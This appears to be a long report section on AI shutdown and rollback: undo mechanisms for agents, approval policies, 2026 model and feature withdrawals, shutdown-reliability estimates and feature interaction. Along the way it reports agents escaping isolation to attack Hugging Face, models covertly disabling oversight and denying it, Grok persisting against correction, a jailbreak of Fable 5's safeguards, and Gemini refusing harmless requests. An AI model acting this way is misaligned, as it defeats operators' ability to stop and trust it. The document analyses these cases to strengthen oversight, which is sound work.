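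GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can leave the change unfinished until the user approves it, which guarantees that the change can be cancelled but may make other users wait. Or it can make the change immediately and rely on a reverse command written by the language model and tested on a small imitation of the database. For files, GoEX uses Git, the standard version-control program, which covers only the folder where someone has set it up.

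Patil and colleagues don't claim that GoEX can undo everything. For actions such as sending email, they limit what the agent can access. For example, an agent asked to send a Slack message never receives the key to a bank account. The paper describes a design and doesn't report how often its undo commands work.

SagaLLM adds sagas to a group of cooperating agents. It records each action, its reasons and the actions that depend on it, so that if a flight booking fails, the software can cancel the hotel and train booked to go with it. Separate agents with short contexts check the plans. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 against four language models on planning problems, such as getting friends to a wedding by 3 p.m. with stops at a gift shop and a tailor. In one model's plan, the stop at the tailor came ten minutes after closing time. When an accident then tripled travel times to the airport,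 only SagaLLM adjusted the schedule correctly.

These results are weak evidence about undoing actions. The agents were revising schedules, and no hotel or airline had to agree to a cancellation. Newer models would probably also make fewer of these planning mistakes.

Another system, STRATUS, makes repairs in small steps and saves a checkpoint for each one. According to *POLAR* (2026), an "undo agent" in STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity indicates that a step should be undone. POLAR instead works out a sequence of reverse actions before the agent acts, and rejects the action if it doesn't seem reversible enough. Checking beforehand is safer where possible, because otherwise an agent may delete something and only then discover that it can't reverse the deletion.

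### Which actions need approval first?

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions by what it would take to undo them. An action is reversible if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A compensable action has a known remedy at a limited cost. An irreversible action, such as disclosing a secret, has no such remedy. Two other classes cover actions that change nothing and actions that are hard to recover from, such as changes to access rights.

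They applied this scheme to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. In their draft ratings, 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, 31 are reversible and 18 compensable, while 115, or 57%, are irreversible. The exact figures are doubtful because AI helped produce the ratings, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same. Nearly all the changes were to a harder-to-undo class, though, so the draft may have been too optimistic.

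One policy is to let an agent take reversible actions on its own but require a person's approval for all others. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how often a similar policy would interrupt it. In 1,209 harmless runs, the policy would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

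The stricter policy would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where one could be identified. A looser policy that required approval only for high-severity actions needed 1,087 approvals and caught 9. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because 11 of the 29 catches depended on treating web page visits as possible data leaks.

At 1.6 approvals per task, a refund agent that handles 20 requests a minute would need about 32 approvals a minute. Staff would soon approve them without reading. Whether an action can be reversed is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. A thank-you email to a customer can't be unsent, but nobody needs to approve it, while a wrongly cancelled medicine order could hurt someone before the pharmacy sent another.

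The shop therefore needs rules that take account of both:

| Action | Class | Possible remedy | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to the agent's memory | Reversible, until someone relies on it | Restore the earlier memory | Let the agent act, and keep a log |
| Refund 40 euros | Compensable | Charge the customer, who may object | Let the agent act within a daily budget |
| Email a delivery date | Irreversible | Send a correction | Let the agent act, after a short delay |
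| Email one customer's address to another | Irreversible | None | Block it |
| Delete old order records | Irreversible without a backup | Restore the backup | Make a backup, then ask a person |

If a shop holds each email its AI agent writes for ten minutes before sending it, staff who notice a fault can cancel the emails written in the last ten minutes. The delay is a small inconvenience to customers who would otherwise have waited for a human reply.

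The budget should be an amount the shop can afford to lose, because compensation may fail.

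## What happened when AI companies withdrew a feature or a whole model?

In June 2026 Anthropic turned off its two newest models for everyone because it couldn't turn them off for only some users. It had released them on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it. On Friday, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and by that night nobody could use either model.

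### An order about some users

Most of this timeline comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds details of the first two days.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
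| Friday, June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The government's letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 for a list of organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

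The order took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It could presumably see where a connection came from, but a regional block would have missed many of the people the order covered, such as a French engineer living in Boston. Where a business had built Fable 5 into its own product, Anthropic might not have known who was using it.

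Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had a substitute. Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse for organisations that used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of US allies.

Public access ended about four and a half hours after the letter. Anthropic's managers were also talking to officials that day, so the delay isn't a good measure of how long the shutdown itself takes.

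### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

The Commerce Department's letter relied on export law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about products that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter didn't describe the danger in any detail.

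Officials told reporters that at least five companies besides Amazon had called them by Friday morning. One official said that no other model was as capable as Mythos, which would explain why a way past its safeguards worried the government more than the same fault in another model. Officials said they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

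Trust between the White House and Anthropic was already low. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked this access without needing a threat. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

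One can reasonably argue for acting first in such a case, because officials who learn of a way past a powerful model's safeguards can't tell within a day how far it goes. A shutdown causes some losses, but officials can reverse it, whereas nobody can take back an attack tool that has already spread.

Anthropic answered that the finding was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. No tester had discovered a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic suspected that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that almost no company could release a new model if one narrow finding were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had also told the government about the launch several times and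 heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Attackers could therefore probably still get most of what the withdrawal denied them by using the same technique on other models. But the tests don't rule out that a more persistent attacker could have got further with Fable 5, which is presumably what the officials feared.

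The order's legal basis is doubtful too. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had for years advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer never sees its weights or code. The essay also describes as odd the department's use of a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign national. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

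### How the models came back

The government first changed the restriction to one Anthropic could enforce. In a letter of June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Anthropic could enforce this because it already chose which organisations could use Mythos and no longer had to know anyone's nationality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

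Anthropic meanwhile trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic sends blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. It says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can retry, and 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate would probably include at least one success. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported.

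The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. A programmer whose request is flagged still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lose much less than if Fable 5 were unavailable. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws, so a diverted user may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The diversion mainly prevents people from using the technique to reach abilities that only the stronger model has.

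The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products worldwide. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was to follow. At first, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

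The classifier was probably not the only reason for the return. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, and Axios found it unclear exactly how the company had resolved the original concerns. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

The withdrawal was much larger than the order required because Anthropic lacked a narrower control. On June 12 it could neither separate users by nationality nor block only the reported behaviour. A person who spoke to Axios said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. If that is right, a classifier that was ready that Friday might have kept the model on for everyone.

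An AI company can't prepare a switch to cut off each group a government might name, and checking nationality would mean asking hundreds of millions of people for identity documents. Lists of approved organisations are more practical. OpenAI used one when the government asked it to give its next model to a small group of partners before releasing it to the public.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A high score would warrant emergency measures, while a low one might warrant only a better classifier. By Anthropic's account, June's jailbreak would score low on at least the first two criteria. But a company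 has an interest in low scores for its own model, so governments may want someone else to do the scoring.

### One feature at a time

Meta made a much smaller withdrawal that July. On July 7 it launched Muse Image, an image generator that let people put someone in a picture by tagging that person's public Instagram account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that this worked for any adult's public account. Critics said Meta should have asked for people's consent first instead of making them opt out. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out.

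On July 10, a little over three days after the launch, Meta updated *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) to announce that it had removed the tagging feature. The rest of the image generator kept running. The feature was presumably easy to remove because it had its own form of input, an @ sign followed by an account name. Meta could stop accepting that input without judging the content of any picture.

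People could still make pictures of strangers after Meta removed the tag. Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* quotes one commentator who saw "a little bit of a misconception about what Meta pulled". Muse Image still accepts photographs, so someone could probably save a picture from a public account and upload it. The withdrawal made misuse less convenient but didn't affect pictures that people had already downloaded.

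In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. The chatbot had produced images of racially diverse soldiers of Nazi Germany. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

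While Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, Gemini could still draw a landscape or a dog and answer questions. But the pause blocked far more than the faulty images. For example, it prevented someone from making a picture of an imaginary farmer for a school poster. Google hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but the pause lasted much longer. Pictures of people began to return only in late August, with a newer image model and at first only for some paying users.

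### The routes that Grok's limits missed

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok's account on X posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a 24-hour period.

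By January 9, users who asked Grok for images in public replies on X got a message that they needed a paid subscription. TechSpot reports that people could still edit images without one on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in its phone app. The separate Grok app remained free to use, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

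X announced tighter limits the following week. It said it would stop Grok's account from editing images of real people in this way and would block users from generating such images on X wherever they were illegal. The announcement didn't mention the standalone Grok site (Matthews, 2026). Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, could still upload a photograph there and have Grok put the person in a bikini. Journalists at The Verge could also still make such edits.

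| Route to Grok's image tools | From January 9 | By January 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Paying users only | X announces a block on undressing real people |
| Grok's other tools inside X | Open to free users | X announces a block where such images are illegal |
| Standalone Grok app and site | Open to free users | No announced change, and still usable for this purpose on the site |

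Restricting one product therefore left the function available through another, because the limits applied to the places where users typed their requests. If all the routes used the same image model, a check on that model would have covered every one, just as a check in front of the payment key covers every helper that a refund agent starts. This check would have been harder to build than a paywall, because it would have had to recognise real people and forbidden edits, while a paywall only has to look up an account.

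The paywall was also an odd restriction, because paying users could still make images that undressed strangers, while everyone else lost the ability to make even harmless ones. It may have discouraged some people by linking their requests to a payment record.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

All of these companies eventually switched something off. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to examine how often that happens. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read reports on 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez resolved their disagreements personally or by rules fixed beforehand, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

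In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. This figure includes systems that their operators later switched off, because under Perez's rules a withdrawal after the harm was complete doesn't count as a stop. In one such case, a shopping mall's security robot ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days.

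The other 241 systems were stopped. Companies or other private organisations withdrew 76 of them, government agencies halted 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped only 32.

Perez then asked why nobody had stopped the 972. In 340 cases, someone had a usable way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, either because nobody had built the necessary technology or because nobody had the legal authority to require a stop that was technically available. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

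| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Of the 51 physical cases without the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 9 involved robots, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. The pattern was similar for agents, which here include self-driving cars. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop for an agent was possible but absent, so new legal powers alone would have done little in most of them.

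Agents were more likely to be stopped (32%) than systems that only produce an output for a person to use (18%). Resistance to being stopped was very rare, and Perez found only two cases. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so the 80% figure isn't an estimate for AI systems in general. An operator who quietly turns off a faulty feature before it hurts anyone will rarely appear in the database. Public harms such as deepfakes are also more likely to be reported than less visible failures.

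Machine coding of the incidents is another source of error. Claude and Codex agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the answer in 5. However, Perez settled the remaining close calls against the article's own argument, and settling them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

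The split between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result. One rule required both models to classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content could count those cases as technical, which would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%.

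Perez's categories for stops also don't separate partial shutdowns from full ones, so the 241 successes can't show which kind works better.

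## Is partial shutdown more reliable than full shutdown?

Suppose the shop's staff can either revoke the refund agent's payment key or stop the agent completely. Whichever they choose, the wrong refunds will end only if someone decides to act, picks the right part to switch off, and has a switch that works and covers every route by which the agent can give money away. The reliability of a shutdown is the chance that all of this happens:

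reliability = P(someone acts) × P(right part) × P(switch works) × P(every route covered)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four are 90%, the harm stops only about 66% of the time.

Staff can carry out a full shutdown without first finding the faulty part, and it blocks more of the routes through which the system could cause harm. A partial shutdown is less disruptive, so people will probably use it sooner and more often, and frequent use reveals faults in the switch.

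### Faults that stay hidden until the next test

A switch can be broken for months before anyone notices, because nothing depends on it until an emergency. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for factories have the same problem, and the international standard IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating how often such a system will fail. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, simplifies it to:

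chance of failure on demand ≈ fault rate × test interval ÷ 2

If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a test every T years finds and repairs them, the chance that the switch is broken at a time t after the last test is about λt. This chance grows from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this average is also the average share of time that the safety function is out of order.

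To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shop's full and partial switches each develop a hidden fault once every ten years on average. The staff test the full switch once a year, because each test interrupts the service, and use the partial switch every week.

- Full switch: 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, or 5%
- Partial switch: 0.1 × (1 ÷ 52) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

With a 5% failure rate, the full switch is broken for about 18 days in an average year. The difference between the two switches comes entirely from how often the staff practice using each one. Testing the full switch every month would lower its failure rate to about 0.4%, but would cause twelve short interruptions a year.

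The formula applies only to safety functions that people rarely need, which HSE takes to mean at most once a year. The weekly uses therefore have to be drills or routine maintenance. If every weekly use were a real emergency, the staff would discover a broken switch only when they needed it, and the chance of failure would be nearer 0.2%.

Weekly use may also test only part of the switch. In an example from HSE, a valve has 0.016 dangerous faults a year and operators can test it fully only every four years, so it fails 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds slightly more than half of the faults, reduces this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests couldn't reduce it below 1.4%. Cloudflare's kill switch had a similar gap in December, since engineers had used it before but never on that type of rule. If weekly use of the shop's partial switch revealed only half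 of its possible faults, and staff tested for the rest once a year, the switch would fail about 2.5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

Software doesn't fit the formula perfectly. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the standard's average is mainly meant for hardware, and models software as having the same chance of failure each time it is used. Under that model, a successful test is only evidence about how often the switch fails. After 52 successes in a row, the staff could be 95% confident that it fails less than about 5.6% of the time. They would need about 3,000 to be as confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. The hardware formula is probably still a fair guide where programmers keep changing the code around a switch, because a change could break the switch at any time.

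### Switching off the wrong part

If the staff identify the faulty part correctly 90% of the time, the partial switch fails to stop the harm in about 10% of cases, twice as often as the full switch. The weekly practice then makes little difference.

Even 90% may be too high when the symptoms resemble an old problem. Perez recounts how operators at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, misdiagnosed high-pressure alarms in 2014. They blamed a long-standing problem with condensate in the vent pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. Similarly, a shop that has had trouble with its agent's system prompt before might restore last week's prompt while a fraudster kept collecting refunds through false records in the agent's memory.

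The staff can still use the full switch if the partial one doesn't work:

| Arrangement | Chance that the harm continues |
|---|---|
| Full switch alone, tested yearly | 5% |
| Partial switch alone, used weekly | 10% |
| Partial switch, then full, if they fail independently | 0.5% |
| The same, with a shared control plane that fails 1% of the time | 1.5% |

The independent case is simply 10% of 5%. The shared control plane triples it, because both switches fail whenever the control plane does.

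Safety engineers allow for this with a number called β, the fraction of faults that disable both of two duplicate systems. In the formulas that The 61508 Association (2024) reproduces from the standard, ignoring repair time, two switches that staff test together are both broken for about this share of the time:

((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

If two full switches are tested yearly, the chance that both fail when needed is about 0.3% if they share no faults and 0.8% if one fault in ten disables both, so it is worth some trouble to make the second switch independent. The shop could use its own dashboard for the partial switch and have the AI company block the shop's account for the full one. An assumed 1% failure rate may also be too low during an incident, since the overload that caused OpenAI's December 2024 outage also blocked its engineers' controls.

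### Routes outside the operator's reach

The table assumes that either switch covers every route to the harm, but even a full shutdown may not. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that redundancy, which engineers add to keep services running, makes a system harder to stop because someone has to find and disable every copy. For example, a full shutdown could miss any of the refund agent's helpers that run on another company's servers.

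In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and got onto the open internet, and 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own machines, but it didn't know whom to ask to shut down the agents. A full shutdown at OpenAI would have covered far more than Hugging Face's defenses did, but OpenAI didn't yet know it was needed.

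### Stops that nobody uses

All of these figures hold only if someone acts. Airline pilots often don't, even when their employer's rules require it. An approach to a runway is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or off its flight path below a set height. The pilots should then abandon the landing and climb away to try again, which is called a go-around. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) estimates that about 4% of approaches are unstable and only around 3% of those end in a go-around.

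To find out why, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) drew on surveys of pilots and their managers. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers paid little attention to whether anyone followed them. The problem has persisted. *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (AIN, 2026) gives a figure of 3% to 5%, and reports that Britain's aviation regulator considers an adverse event, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely when pilots continue an unstable approach. Yet many of these flights land without incident, which crews can mistake for evidence that the approach was safe enough.

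Pilots are sometimes right to continue an unstable approach. Crews in Blajev and Curtis's project reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and the regulator lets a captain land if a specific hazard makes going around more dangerous than landing. The 3% figure also can't be applied directly to AI companies, because most unstable approaches do no harm, whereas the shop's staff would be looking at refunds that had already gone wrong.

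Perez's incidents are a closer comparison. Something stopped the system in 241 of them, about 41% of the 581 where a usable stop was available. In the other 340, nobody used the stop.

Reminding people that a switch exists may help. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. Riders had walked past him, though there was a marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but an AI company could easily remind its staff where the switches are and when they are expected to use them.

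People's reluctance to shut a system down fully is a good reason to build partial switches. In the example, the partial switch would stop the harm about 90% of the time if the shop's staff always used it. The full switch would match that only if they used it in about 95% of the same emergencies, which seems very unlikely if companies are as hesitant about full shutdowns as O'Brien and colleagues expected.

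Software can take over some of these decisions. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. Perez cites a study of AI agents that drift from their task, in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. Operators are more likely to let such a monitor suspend one tool than stop a whole service, because a false alarm would be less disruptive.

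### Half-measures

Having a less disruptive partial shutdown available may also make staff slower to shut down the whole system. Once they have revoked the agent's payment key, refunds fall to zero and the dashboard looks normal. But if a fraudster has planted instructions in the agent's memory, it may still be emailing out discount codes that nobody is tracking.

The 0.5% figure for using both switches assumes that the staff always notice when the partial switch fails. If they notice only four times out of five, the harm continues in about 2.4% of cases. The staff also lose time waiting to see whether the partial switch has worked.

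The shop can reduce both problems by deciding beforehand what counts as failure. For instance, it could agree to stop the whole agent if anyone improperly receives money or a discount code in the two minutes after staff revoke the key. Staff would have to check what customers received, since the number of refunds would show only that the key no longer worked.

### When stopping is dangerous

A full shutdown can itself cause harm if people or machines depend on the system for safety. Driverless taxis have provided several recent examples.

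On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many sent requests at once that replies came late. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

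Nobody had ordered these cars to stop. Waiting for confirmation was a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light, but it became dangerous when many cars did it together. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", its term for a car's safe state, should include a minimum requirement. Under such a requirement, pausing in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, might not qualify.

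Waymo later suspended the service deliberately. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This was a full shutdown of the service in the area, but it was much safer than cutting off every car where it stood. Tow trucks still spent hours removing Waymos.

The failure in Wuhan on March 31, 2026 was closer to an abrupt shutdown of a whole fleet. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 taxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused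 by 'system failure', police say* (2026), police said there were no injuries and blamed a "system failure". It is unclear from that description whether the cars stopped as a precaution or broke down, but in either case they stopped in unsafe places.

Weather can cause the same problem. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

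Chemical plants have had set shutdown sequences for decades, and Perez describes the layers of protection around them. Operators first respond to an alarm. If a measurement still crosses a set limit, automatic valves bring the plant to a safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as backups. Many plants are also designed to move towards a safe state if they lose power or a signal. Under US law, a court that halts dangerous work must let the employer stop in a "safe and orderly manner".

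A system may also need protection after it has been stopped. In July 2013, an oil train was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters cut its fuel and electrical power, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

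Standards for industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and slowing the machine under control first. An AI agent doing important work could have two similar commands. For example, an agent given the controlled stop command halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might accept no new tasks, finish or reverse the transfer, hand over to staff, and then stop. Operators would use the immediate stop only when letting the agent continue for even a few minutes was more dangerous than leaving the records half moved.

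### When to shut everything down first

The choice depends on how likely the partial switch is to fail and how much damage would follow. The benefit of starting with a full shutdown is roughly:

(chance the partial switch fails − chance the full switch fails) × damage before anyone notices

Suppose stopping the refund agent completely would cost the shop 1,000 euros more in lost business than revoking its payment key. The agent is giving away 2,000 euros a minute, and the staff would need five minutes to notice that revoking the key had failed, so a failure would cost 10,000 euros.

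| Situation | Benefit of a full shutdown | Better first step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are 90% sure which part is faulty | 5% × 10,000 = 500 euros | Partial |
| Staff have only a 50% chance of guessing right | 45% × 10,000 = 4,500 euros | Full |
| The same 50% chance, but a cap limits refunds to 400 euros an hour | 45% × 33 = 15 euros | Partial |

An operator who doesn't know what caused a fault should usually shut down the whole system, unless something else already limits the damage. Staff can then restore one function at a time and watch for the fault to return, which may show them where it was.

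Full shutdown should also come first when the harm is irreversible or spreads faster than people can check whether a partial shutdown has worked. If the agent were emailing customers' addresses to strangers, a single failed partial shutdown might allow more damage than an afternoon without customer service would cause.

The calculation doesn't hold if the system may be working against its operators. A 90% chance of picking the right part gives little protection if the agent can look for any route the staff left open. The agent may also mislead them about which part to switch off. Perez reviews experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned. When this is possible, the operator should stop every copy and helper at once, using controls that the agent can't reach, such as revoking credentials at the bank or cutting network connections.

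Where an abrupt stop is dangerous, the operator should normally use the staged procedure even if one of these conditions applies. Hostile control is the hardest exception, because a staged shutdown relies on the system to carry out its last instructions. If attackers had taken over a fleet of driverless taxis, telling the cars to pull over and park might leave the attackers in control for several more minutes. Stopping the cars in traffic could then be safer, despite the collisions it might cause.

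## How can switching off one part disturb the others?

When operators switch off one part of a system, the rest keeps running in a combination that may never have been tried. Parts that work well alone can fail when combined. Telephone engineers ran into this problem decades before AI agents existed and called it feature interaction.

### Call blocking and voice mail

Computer-controlled exchanges, which appeared in the 1960s, let phone companies add features such as call forwarding. Different programmers usually wrote the features and tested them separately. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a customer who has call waiting, which announces a second call during a conversation, and also forwards calls when the line is busy. When a second call arrives, the exchange can announce it or forward it, and either choice stops the other feature from working.

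Interactions are harder to spot when the features belong to different people. Suppose parents block calls from the family phone to a certain number. Their son calls a friend who forwards calls to that number, and he gets through. If the exchange doesn't forward the call, the friend's forwarding feature fails instead.

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a case that closely resembles a partial shutdown. A customer blocks all calls from one person. The block stops the phone from ringing, but the exchange then treats the call as unanswered and starts voice mail, so the blocked caller can still leave a message.

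Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful. When a line is busy, the exchange could forward the call, take a message or try again later. Programmers can rank these features so that only the highest-ranked one acts. The refund agent could use a similar ranking. With its refund tool off, it might pass the customer to staff, offer a voucher or apologise, and the shop should decide in advance which comes first.

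### Six tests for ten switches

Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten on-off switches would take 17 hours at one minute per test, and testing all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty would take two years.

Testing every pair of settings is much quicker. For any two switches, a pair test has to include both on, both off, and each on without the other. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, document a method that does this for ten switches in six tests. With the switches labelled A to J, it gives:

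| Test | Switches that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each switch is on in three of the last five tests, and no two switches are on in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two switches are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each switch is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in test 1. The same method can cover up to 35 switches with eight tests.

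A team that only turns off one switch at a time would run ten tests and never see two functions off together.

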